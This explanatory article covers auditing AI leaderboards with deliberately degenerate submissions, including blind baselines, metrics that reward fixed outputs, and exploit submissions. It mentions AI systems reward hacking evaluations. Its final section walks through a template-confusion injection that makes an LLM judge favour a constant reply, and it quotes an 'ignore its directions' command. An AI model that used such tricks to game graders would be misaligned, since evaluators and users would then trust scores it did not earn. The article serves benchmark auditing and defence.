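# Auditing AI leaderboards with deliberately degenerate submissions

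## Leaderboards, automatic scorers and submissions that cannot do the task

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, a shared set of tasks. Companies quote their rankings when they release a model, and the rankings influence which systems people buy, fund and deploy. Software usually assigns the scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, defines an automated evaluation as one in which no person directly judges whether each answer is correct.

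This saves a great deal of labour, but nobody may notice when the software gives credit for work that was not done. An evaluator can check for this by scoring a degenerate submission, an entry that cannot have the ability the benchmark measures. Such entries can do very well. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an 86.5% length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark for a reply that never changed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty replies beat a GPT-4o-based agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

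### From a task to a rank

A benchmark might have 500 tasks, each with an input and a criterion for success. The harness, which is the software that runs a system on the tasks and computes its score, gives the system each input and collects its output. The output may be a line of text or, if the system is an agent (a system that uses tools over many steps), an edited file or a changed database. A scorer turns the output into a number, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, though some benchmarks give partial credit. Because outputs vary between runs, evaluators may repeat each task several times. The harness then averages the numbers, and the leaderboard sorts the systems by their averages. With 500 pass-or-fail tasks, one percentage point is five tasks, so scoring errors on a handful of tasks can swap two systems with adjacent ranks.

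Scorers come in five main kinds:

- An answer key holds the correct answers, and the scorer compares the output with them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, works this way.
- A formula or trained metric measures how close an output is to a good one. The formula BLEU counts word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one; a trained metric is a model that has learned to predict human ratings.
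- An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other systems. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 picks the better of two replies to each of 805 instructions, one from the system under test and one from a reference model.
- A check of an environment's final state looks at what an agent left behind. OSWorld gives an agent a computer to operate, then inspects its files, settings and databases.
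- Software tests run the code that a system wrote. In SWE-bench Verified the system gets a bug report from a real Python project, and its patch passes if the failing tests now succeed and the other tests still do.

Many benchmarks mix these scoring methods. WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, uses string matching, an LLM judge and state checks. The state check is partly a defence against agents that report success they did not achieve. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes that WebArena and OSWorld grade the state after the episode, not the agent's own claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that writes that it has booked the flight, but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

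The usual way to check an automatic scorer is to compare its scores with human judgement on a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. But a sample of ordinary answers contains few that are completely worthless, so a scorer can match human judgement on nearly all of them and still give an empty reply an unreasonable score.

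### Why a worthless entry is informative

Nobody knows in advance what score an ordinary entry should get. A model that scores 62% may deserve 62%, or it may deserve 55% and have received 7 points of unearned credit. A degenerate submission removes this uncertainty because it is built to be unable to do the task. Its score is the benchmark's floor score, and the amount by which that score exceeds chance is error in the benchmark.

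Chemists use a blank for the same purpose. To measure lead in river water, a chemist also runs pure water through the same bottles, reagents and instrument. Any lead detected in the pure water came from the procedure. This is called a negative control. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in AI-assisted science, stresses that the control has to pass through the whole analysis, since a shallow control underestimates the error. For a leaderboard, that means running the dummy through the official harness, with the same scorer and averaging as every other submission.

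A submission that cannot do the task often has an expected score above zero. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25% on average, and with 400 questions the standard deviation is about two percentage points, so guessing could easily produce 27% but almost never 40%. MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, grades replies from 1 to 10, so even the worst possible entry gets a 1. For a head-to-head comparison of chatbots, Zheng and colleagues say an irrelevant fixed reply should have a win rate of zero, because human raters would never prefer it. The expected score of such a submission is harder to determine for similarity metrics, since some of them give unrelated data a positive value. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, recommends shuffling the data, typically 500 times, and scoring each shuffle to see what scores occur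 when there is no relationship.

*Phantom Evidence* also suggests dividing one by the floor score on a multiple-choice test to get the effective number of options. For example, if a system scores 50% on a four-option test without seeing the questions, the test effectively has two options.

*Plausible but Not Valid* points out that if a leaderboard compares only language models with one another, they could all do worse than a simple statistical method that uses no language model, and the leaderboard would not show it. Adding three to five such baselines takes almost no computation.

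Laboratories run a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance, alongside the blank, because a blank also reads zero on an instrument that is switched off. The equivalent for a leaderboard is a reference solution, a known correct solution that the evaluator runs to check that the scorer accepts correct work. Anthropic recommends writing one for each task, since it shows that the task is solvable and that the grader works.

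### The chain from ability to score

When a dummy does score, the next job is to find out what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues split the path from ability to score into two links, each of which should hold in both directions:

ability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive score

Task validity means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the system completed the task. If both hold, a submission without the ability cannot complete the task, so it can get a positive score only by luck. If a dummy submission scores higher than luck can explain, at least one of the two does not hold.

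The score alone does not show whether outcome validity or task validity failed. Suppose an agent has to repair a bug. If its patch leaves the bug in place and the tests pass anyway, the scorer wrongly reports success and outcome validity failed. If the agent copied the finished repair from a folder that the benchmark's designers forgot to remove, the bug is gone and the scorer correctly reports success. Task validity failed, because copying a file is not the ability that the benchmark should measure. Somebody has to look at what the submission produced to tell these cases apart.

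Dummy submissions catch only undeserved credit. An evaluator who feeds a scorer many worthless answers can estimate its false positive rate, the share of them that it accepts as correct. A reference solution checks for undeserved failure. A benchmark can pass both checks and still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than the concept in its title. For example, a test of long multiplication might give every dummy a zero and still be poor evidence about "reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that this problem is widespread.

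### The family of degenerate submissions

The dummies differ in what they lack, and so in which faults they can expose.

| Degenerate submission | What it does | What a high score suggests | Link it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output (null model) | Returns the same text whatever the input | One answer dominates the key, or the scorer responds to something other than content | Task validity under an answer key, outcome validity under an LLM judge |
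| Empty output | Returns no text | The scorer treats a missing answer as a correct one | Outcome validity |
| Random output | Picks labels or actions by chance | The tasks are easy to guess | Task validity |
| Input-blind baseline | Answers without the question, image or other input that the task should require | The remaining material gives the answer away | Task validity |
| Do-nothing agent | Takes no action or returns an empty reply | The starting state already counts as success | Either |
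| Exploit submission | Raises its score by using a flaw in the grading | The tested system can influence something the grader relies on | Mainly outcome validity |

The null model appears twice in the last column because "success" means different things under different scorers. A submission that always picks C on a multiple-choice test gives the right answer whenever C is right, and the scorer correctly counts it. But a fixed sentence that ignores the instruction doesn't answer it, so a win under an LLM judge is the judge's error.

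An input-blind baseline is usually a capable model that is degenerate only with respect to the ability being tested. A system that answers questions about photographs without receiving them may have learned a lot about what photographs tend to show. Its score measures how much of the test a system can pass without looking at the photographs.

When a do-nothing agent passes a task, it can be hard to classify the failure as one of task validity or outcome validity. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent for a ticket change that the rules forbid. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. If the task is to keep the records correct, task validity failed, because the idle agent completed the task without knowing the rules. If the task is to recognise and decline a forbidden request, outcome validity failed, because the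 scorer passed an agent that did neither. Zhu and colleagues discuss their τ-bench case under task validity but log it against their checks for outcome validity. The classification matters less than the fix, which is to require some evidence that the agent made the decision.

Most of these dummies make no attempt to win. An exploit submission does, so it estimates how much credit a determined entrant could extract. It tests the trust boundary, the line between what the tested system can change and what the grader relies on. That line is in the wrong place if, for example, an agent can edit the file from which the harness later reads the score. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for such flaws. Each exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point, use only information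 and actions open to a model under evaluation, and not alter the benchmark beforehand. Without rules like these, a successful exploit would show only that someone with access to the machine can change the score.

The concern behind exploit submissions is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Ordinary AI systems sometimes do this unprompted. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman describe it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. An auditor uses an exploit submission to look for the same gap, preferably before a tested model finds it.

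### Contamination and wrong answer keys

Two better-known complaints about benchmarks call for different tests. One is contamination, which means that a system was trained on the test items, or close copies, and so scores higher than it would on unseen items. A null model has no training, so contamination cannot explain its score, but its score also cannot show whether other entrants have memorised the test. *CleanScore* (2026) tests for memorisation by comparing results on a public item with results on new forms of it, and validates the method by training small open models on data with test material planted in it. An input-blind baseline that is a trained model might recognise an item from the answer options alone, in which case its score reflects both memory and clues in the wording.

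Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for a different problem, in which a model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the internet. This depends on what the system can access while it works, which auditors can check with an exploit submission.

Errors in the answer key or the grading script tend to have the opposite effect and fail good work. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, which has language models cross-check a benchmark's instructions, solutions and scripts for broken specifications and for rules that reject valid alternatives. An empty reply should score zero whether the key is right or wrong, so submitting one cannot expose these mistakes. Testing with a reference solution can also miss them if the evaluator copied it from the faulty key.

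To find these errors, an evaluator has to read the benchmark itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* sorts existing audits by which part of the benchmark they examine, such as the task files, the grader scripts or the records of what an agent did. An evaluator running a constant or empty submission needs only a way to submit it and see its score, so this check works even when the test items are secret.

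## Scores earned without reading the question

When a degenerate submission scores well against a plain answer key, the fault is usually in the questions, not the scorer. Similarity formulas and trained metrics fail differently because they measure something that usually correlates with quality, and a worthless output can still score high on it.

### Chance, majority and partial information

The chance floor is the score expected from random guessing. With four options per question it is 25%, however the correct answers are distributed. If the number of options varies, the floor is the average, across questions, of one divided by the number of options. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a chance floor of 41.8% for CV-Bench, a set of questions about images, which implies that many of its questions offer only two or three options.

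The majority-class floor is the score of a null model that always gives the most common label. It is never below the chance floor and can be far above it. In Add-one RTE, a small language dataset with two labels, the more common label covers 85.27% of the test items, according to *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). An accuracy of 86% on that dataset would sound good but be less than one percentage point above the floor.

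The chance and majority floors both describe a system that ignores the items completely. An input-blind baseline is given part of each item, and that part may contain clues. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 with each answer, so that both floors are 50%. Twenty of the questions contain the word "never", and the answer to 18 of those is no. The other 80 then have 48 yeses and 32 noes. A system that answers no whenever it finds "never", and yes otherwise, gets 18 + 48 = 66 right without understanding any question.

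In general, the best score that a blind system can reach is

Σᵥ P(v) · maxᵧ P(y | v)

where v is the visible part of an item and y is a label. For each visible pattern, the system gives whichever label is most common among the items with that pattern. The result cannot be lower than the majority-class floor, since always giving the majority label is one of the rules open to a blind system. It is higher whenever some visible clue changes which label is most likely. A real baseline has to learn these clues from a limited number of examples, so its score usually understates what a perfect blind system could get.

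### Inference without the premise

The best-known demonstrations date from 2018 and concern natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), so the answer should depend on both sentences.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. They used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly classified 67.0% of the test set of SNLI, a large Stanford dataset, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset that draws on fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres,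 it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The clues came from the way people had written the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. They took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often used a negation or wrote that the people in the photo were asleep, which conflicts with almost any activity. For neutral sentences they added a purpose or a cause, and for true ones they made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues think the instructions primed workers to do this, because the example in them turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

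Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a neural sentence encoder that received only the hypothesis. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against 34.3%. On SPR, a dataset about the properties of people and things in an event, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. On the other four datasets it defaulted to the majority label, so high hypothesis-only scores are not inevitable in this task.

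To find the give-away words, they computed for each word w the share of its occurrences that came with a given label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In one count of SNLI, "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Grammar was also a clue in FN+, a dataset whose creators had swapped words for automatic paraphrases, because bad swaps tended to produce ungrammatical sentences. The blind model had apparently learned to use this clue. The researchers read 50 sentences that it had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed, and found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the second.

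To test how much ordinary systems relied on the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into items that their blind classifier got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"), then tested three leading systems that received both sentences. On SNLI, all three scored 21 to 23 points lower on the hard items. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, though 72.7% is also evidence of real ability, because a system that relied only on the blind classifier's clues would get nearly all the hard items wrong too.

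*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that blind classifiers also do well on hypotheses written by three language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that language models' sentences share patterns of their own.

### Answering from the options alone

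According to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that language models generally beat chance on multiple-choice tests when shown only the options, without the question. They considered that a model may have memorised the item during training or may infer the question from the options. For example, a reader given the options Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice might guess that the question asks for the capital of France. It remains unclear how much each explanation contributes.

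*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering still beat chance when they see only the answer options, but that much longer reasoning did not significantly raise their options-only accuracy. Training a model to reason also raised its accuracy more on complete questions than on the options alone, so most of the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on having the question.

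A model's success on an item from the options alone is weak evidence that the item is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, has three language models answer without the question and takes a majority vote, because the results from any single model are noisy. When the question is restored, models are much more accurate on the items they can answer from the options alone than on other items, as one would expect if those items contain shortcuts. But when BenchMarker accounts for how the models succeeded, accuracy is slightly lower on the items it flags as shortcuts than on the rest. One plausible reason is that a model that knows the subject well can recognise the only true statement among four. Such an item is easy but may not be flawed.

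### Image benchmarks without the images

Image benchmarks can be tested the same way, by withholding the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each item under four conditions: the full input, the image with the options, the question with the options, and the options alone. The options and the answer format are the same in all four. If a model succeeds with the options alone, the options contain a clue to the answer. If it also needs the question but not the image, the item tests language or general knowledge.

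*MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with the images removed. On average, they kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The models often described an image they had not been given and reasoned from that description. Guessing accounts for part of the retained accuracy. If a model scores 80% with the images and 60% without them on a four-option test, it has kept 75% of its accuracy but only 64% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

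A second experiment in *MIRAGE* does not have this problem. The researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public portion of ReXVQA, a set of questions about radiology images. On the held-out test set, still without images, it beat the leading AI models and the average of the radiologists. The base model was older than ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test beforehand. Unlike the radiologists, it had practised on thousands of similar questions, and this evidently helped more on this test than seeing the scans.

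Templates are a common source of such patterns. VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and its designers generated most of the questions with a program. Brown and colleagues found that the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can learn these patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that they had generated from other scenes using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without video (from 25.9 to 44.7). A leaderboard would have shown only the gain with video and presented it as a gain in spatial reasoning.

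Even very capable models can score low when part of the question is missing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. It scored 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when they were included. The tasks have no answer options to choose from. The model writes its own answers, and a judge marks them against a rubric. Over three attempts, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. The paper attributes most of the passes to lucky guesses on two-way questions.

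### Background knowledge or artefact

A benchmark's designers can object that a blind model is using knowledge of the world, which an intelligent system ought to have. The blind model that Poliak and colleagues tested on SPR correctly labeled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, but it failed when the subject was a phrase like "Each side", whose meaning depends on the missing premise. They distinguish this use of world knowledge from learned statistical quirks and don't consider it strictly an error, although they still think the interesting items are the ones that need the premise.

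Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. MMMU contains questions with images from many academic disciplines. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Some of that success is legitimate if the score is meant to reflect expert knowledge. But if it is meant to show that a model can read diagrams, a question the model can answer without the diagram is no evidence either way. Brown and colleagues therefore count anything that makes the image redundant as a shortcut, whatever its origin.

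The origin of such a score still matters for repairing the test. One method for finding it splits the test set randomly into five parts. A text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions and correct answers in four parts and then answers the questions in the fifth. This is repeated for each part, so the model answers every question without having trained on it. The resulting score is then compared with the same model's score before this training. The earlier score reflects what the model already knew, and the difference reflects what it could learn from patterns in this particular test.

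| Benchmark (multiple-choice questions) | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on the other folds | Difference | GPT-4o, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |

The Qwen2-7B columns give the average probability the model assigned to the correct option, while the last column gives ordinary accuracy, so the Qwen2-7B scores can be compared with one another but not with the last column. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

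VSI-Bench and MMMU are nearly opposite cases. An untrained blind model scores at chance on VSI-Bench, but this doesn't show that the test requires the video, because training adds 13.6 points, or 17.9 when questions with numerical answers are included. On MMMU, training adds almost nothing by the same measure and 5.4 points by ordinary accuracy, so patterns in the test probably explain little of GPT-4o's 52.3%. Brown and colleagues' comparison of three sizes of one model family supports this, since without images the larger models did better on MMMU but no better on VSI-Bench. MMStar is a useful control because its designers had already removed questions that language models could answer blind. An untrained blind model scores near chance on it, as on VSI-Bench, but training adds much less.

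This method cannot separate knowledge from contamination, and GPT-4o may have been trained on some of MMMU's questions. A small difference is also only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and no blind test can detect a clue in the image itself. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns. Random folds can put questions about the same room on both sides of the split, which might let the model learn about the rooms rather than the test, but keeping each room within one fold reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

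Designers can remove the questions with the most predictable answers. Brown and colleagues removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions this way. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. But deletion can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make "no" a sign that the answer is something else. They would prefer to balance such words across the labels.

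### A translation that suits every source sentence

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so the scorer estimates how good an output is. In machine translation, BLEURT is a trained metric, built on a language model, that compares the output with a human reference translation. On ordinary translations, it agrees with people better than the older formula BLEU does.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested six metrics by training translation systems to maximise them. They first trained each system in the normal way, on human translations. Then they fine-tuned it with minimum risk training, which minimises

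R(θ) = Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

summed over source sentences x and candidate translations ŷ. Here P is the probability that a system with parameters θ gives to a candidate, y is the reference translation, and Δ is the penalty according to the chosen metric. In practice the system proposes 12 candidates for each sentence, the metric scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely.

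With BLEURT as the metric, an English-to-German system's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score dropped to zero. The system had begun to produce the same few German sentences, praising a hotel's location and helpful staff, for all kinds of English input. Its two most frequent outputs, which were almost identical, accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and one of these outputs scored highly even against unrelated references, with 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine.

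The authors trace this to the training data. The German-English corpus contained many hotel reviews, and BLEURT was trained on data from such corpora, plus many automatically generated examples. They suggest this probably led BLEURT to reward a familiar kind of sentence regardless of the reference, but they did not test this by retraining it. BARTScore, another metric, failed in a different way. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, so it rewarded predictability instead of accuracy. Because repetition is easy to predict, the system trained on BARTScore learned to repeat the name of a holiday island.

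The hotel text is closer to an exploit than to an innocent constant, because nobody would think of submitting it by chance. But Yan and colleagues were not trying to attack BLEURT when they trained on it, and any team that trains on the metric used for ranking could get the same result. The failure was also limited. BLEURT worked reasonably well as a training target for translation into English, and training on BLEU, BERTScore, COMET or UniTE did not cause a similar collapse. Scoring the outputs with a second metric exposed the problem immediately.

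### One more carbon atom

Chemists use generative models to propose molecules that might become drugs. In a common benchmark, the model receives a reference set of about 250,000 known molecules, called ZINC 250k, and must generate 10,000 others. The benchmark measures validity (the share that obey the rules of chemical bonding), novelty (the share absent from the reference set) and uniqueness (the share that are not duplicates).

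Renz and colleagues proposed AddCarbon in 2019 as a deliberately trivial competitor. It picks a random molecule from the reference set and adds one carbon atom. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) reports that AddCarbon's output is 100% valid, 99.94% novel and 99.86% unique. Ten learned models in the paper's comparison, several of them elaborate neural networks, score about the same, though one reaches only 94.80% on uniqueness and another only 96.35% on validity. Adding one atom is enough to earn a high novelty score because the score measures only whether each molecule is missing from the reference set, although it was meant to show that a model can invent molecules.

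AddCarbon's score shows that these three measures cannot be used to determine whether a model does more than make small changes to known molecules. It does not prove that the learned models are useless, or even that small changes are. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato also tested a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies known molecules and keeps the best ones. On a separate benchmark for generating molecules with particular properties, it beat every method the benchmark's creators had tested. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato suspect that some neural networks also produce variants of known molecules, only less directly.

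Adding a measure of realism helps, but only in combination with novelty, because a dummy can score highly on either measure alone. The chemistry benchmark GuacaMol includes the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD), which compares the overall distribution of generated molecules with that of real ones and which GuacaMol converts into a score where 1 is best. *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments* reports a negative control with perfect validity and 0.947 for novelty, but only 0.397 on FCD. A second dummy, which returns random molecules from the training set, scores 0.929 on FCD, higher than every learned model in the table, but zero for novelty.

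### Predicting that nothing happens

A more recent case comes from biology, where virtual-cell models predict how a drug or a switched-off gene changes the activity of thousands of genes in a cell. Most genes barely respond. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) warns that metrics computed over all genes can therefore overstate how well a model predicts the effects of a particular treatment. *MRFlow* (2026) includes two constant predictors among its baselines, one of which always returns the average untreated cell, and scores them with the same script as the neural networks. It also cites recent studies in which simple baselines were highly competitive.

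An invented example with ten genes shows how a constant prediction can win. Suppose the genes' activity levels in an untreated cell are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each drug in the test raises a different gene by 3 units and leaves the other nine unchanged. The metric is mean squared error, so lower is better.

- The constant output is always the untreated profile. It is wrong by 3 on one gene and exactly right on nine, so its error is (3² + 9 × 0²) / 10 = 0.9.
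- The honest system identifies the right gene for every drug and predicts a rise of 2. It is also off by 1 on each of the other genes. Its error is (1² + 9 × 1²) / 10 = 1.0.

The constant wins, although it contains no information about any drug. Mean squared error has measured how closely an output resembles a typical cell.

Switching to R², the share of variance explained, does not help. R² is 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean). If we take the mean across the genes of one cell, the denominator is about 8,000, because the genes start at such different levels. The numerators are 9 and 10, so both systems score 0.999.

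The usual remedy is to score only the genes that changed, as *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* does alongside its overall metrics. In the example, the constant's error is then 3² = 9 and the honest system's is 1² = 1, so the honest system correctly ranks higher. But a different dummy, which predicts a rise of 3 in every gene for every drug, gets a perfect error of 0 on the genes that changed. Its error over all ten genes is 9 × 3² / 10 = 8.1, by far the worst of the three.

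## A constant response that wins under LLM judges

An answer key or a formula grades every submission the same way, but an LLM judge reads the submission alongside its grading instructions, and the submission's text can change how the judge interprets them. In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported building a null model, which gives the same response to every prompt, for each of three widely used chatbot benchmarks. On all three, the null model matched or beat the best verified entry of the time.

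### Three benchmarks with one judge

Developers used these benchmarks as quick substitutes for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Collecting enough votes for a new model can take weeks or months. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* reproduces, a full run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

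In the study, GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023, was the judge for all three:

- AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the entrant with a reference model, which is also GPT-4-1106-Preview, on 805 instructions. The win rate is the average probability that the judge gives to the entrant, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one. An entrant as good as the reference gets 50%.
- Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts. The paper that introduced it, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describes a pipeline in which language models pick challenging prompts from large collections of user conversations. The judge writes its own answer first, then compares the entrant with an older model, GPT-4-0314, on a five-level scale from "much better" to "much worse".
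- MT-Bench has 80 questions and no opponent, only a grade for each reply. Zheng and colleagues report the score for the first turn of each conversation.

LLM judges often pick the first reply, or the last, regardless of quality. AlpacaEval therefore puts the two replies in random order, so that each entrant's reply comes first about half the time and a fixed bias toward one position cancels out.

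### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

LLM judges also favour long replies. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this by changing only the prompt given to the reference model. The model scored 50.0% against itself with its usual prompt, 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

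P(entrant wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ · tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the differences)

The model term represents the entrant's quality relative to the reference model. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the length term, φ measures how strongly length affects this entrant's results, and the tanh function levels off, so a reply a thousand words longer than the reference model's gets little more credit than one five hundred words longer. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction when the length term is set to zero. It estimates how often the entrant would win if its replies were as long as the reference model's.

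This worked well on ordinary models. The reference model's score now varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts, and the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Models with short replies gained most. GPT-4-0613, whose replies averaged 1,140 characters compared with 2,049 for the reference, went from 15.8% to 30.2%.

Dubois and colleagues saw that a cheater could exploit this credit for short replies. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's replies to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression explain losses through the model term where it can. This lowered the predicted win rate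 to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

### What the cheater can see and do

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do. In this one, the cheater cannot see the test instructions or access the judge's parameters, but can query the judge through its public interface. The cheater also knows the judging template, the standard wording into which the harness inserts each instruction and reply. In one experiment on defences, Zheng and colleagues withhold the template too.

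These conditions are realistic, since anyone could buy access to GPT-4 and the benchmarks had published their templates. They also mean that hiding the test instructions offers no protection, because the null model's output doesn't depend on them and its author doesn't need to know them.

### Persuasion fails

Zheng and colleagues first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive replies, none of which answered any instruction. In some, ChatGPT claimed that the reply met every criterion for accuracy and relevance. In others, it wrote that evaluators usually rate such replies highly. On AlpacaEval 2.0 these replies won less than 1% of the time, and a command for the judge to ignore its directions and name the entrant as the winner scored 0.0%.

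So AlpacaEval 2.0 passes the simplest version of the null-model test. An auditor who submitted an ordinary fixed sentence, or even a boastful one, would have found a floor score near zero and might have concluded that the judge was sound. (Judges that hold a reference answer can fail even this simple test: *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some accept a single punctuation mark as correct.)

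Older attacks on LLM judges did no better. Zheng and colleagues adapted three published methods to the null-model setting. Two of them search for a string of words or symbols that pushes the judge towards a high score. All three methods scored between 0.0% and 0.6%.

### Template confusion

The successful reply exploits how the judge receives its input. The grading instructions, the user's instruction and the two replies reach the judge as one continuous text. Headings, brackets and quotation marks separate the parts, but an entrant can type those marks too. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data through separate channels, but the judge in these benchmarks receives both through the same channel.

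In AlpacaEval's template, each of the two replies has a label, and the judge responds with the label of the better one. Zheng and colleagues' text starts by imitating the end of its own slot, so that whatever follows looks like part of the template. It tells the judge to disregard the replies above. Then it presents a counterfeit task, consisting of an instruction to output nothing and two empty replies that carry the real labels in reverse order. After that the genuine template resumes and asks which reply is better. If the judge takes the counterfeit task for the real one, the entrant can win from either position:

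- If the entrant is second, the judge seems to be comparing two identical empty replies. GPT-4-1106-Preview tends to choose the first when nothing separates them. Because the labels are reversed, the first empty reply carries the entrant's label.
- If the entrant is first, the reference model's genuine reply comes after the counterfeit task and looks like an attempt at it. The instruction was to output nothing, so a full and helpful reply appears to disobey it. The empty reply with the entrant's label appears to comply.

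Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't protect against this text, because randomizing only cancels an advantage that depends on one position, and this text won in both. If the text had won every time in one position and never in the other, its raw win rate would have been about 50%, but it was 59.5%. Its length-controlled win rate was 76.8%.

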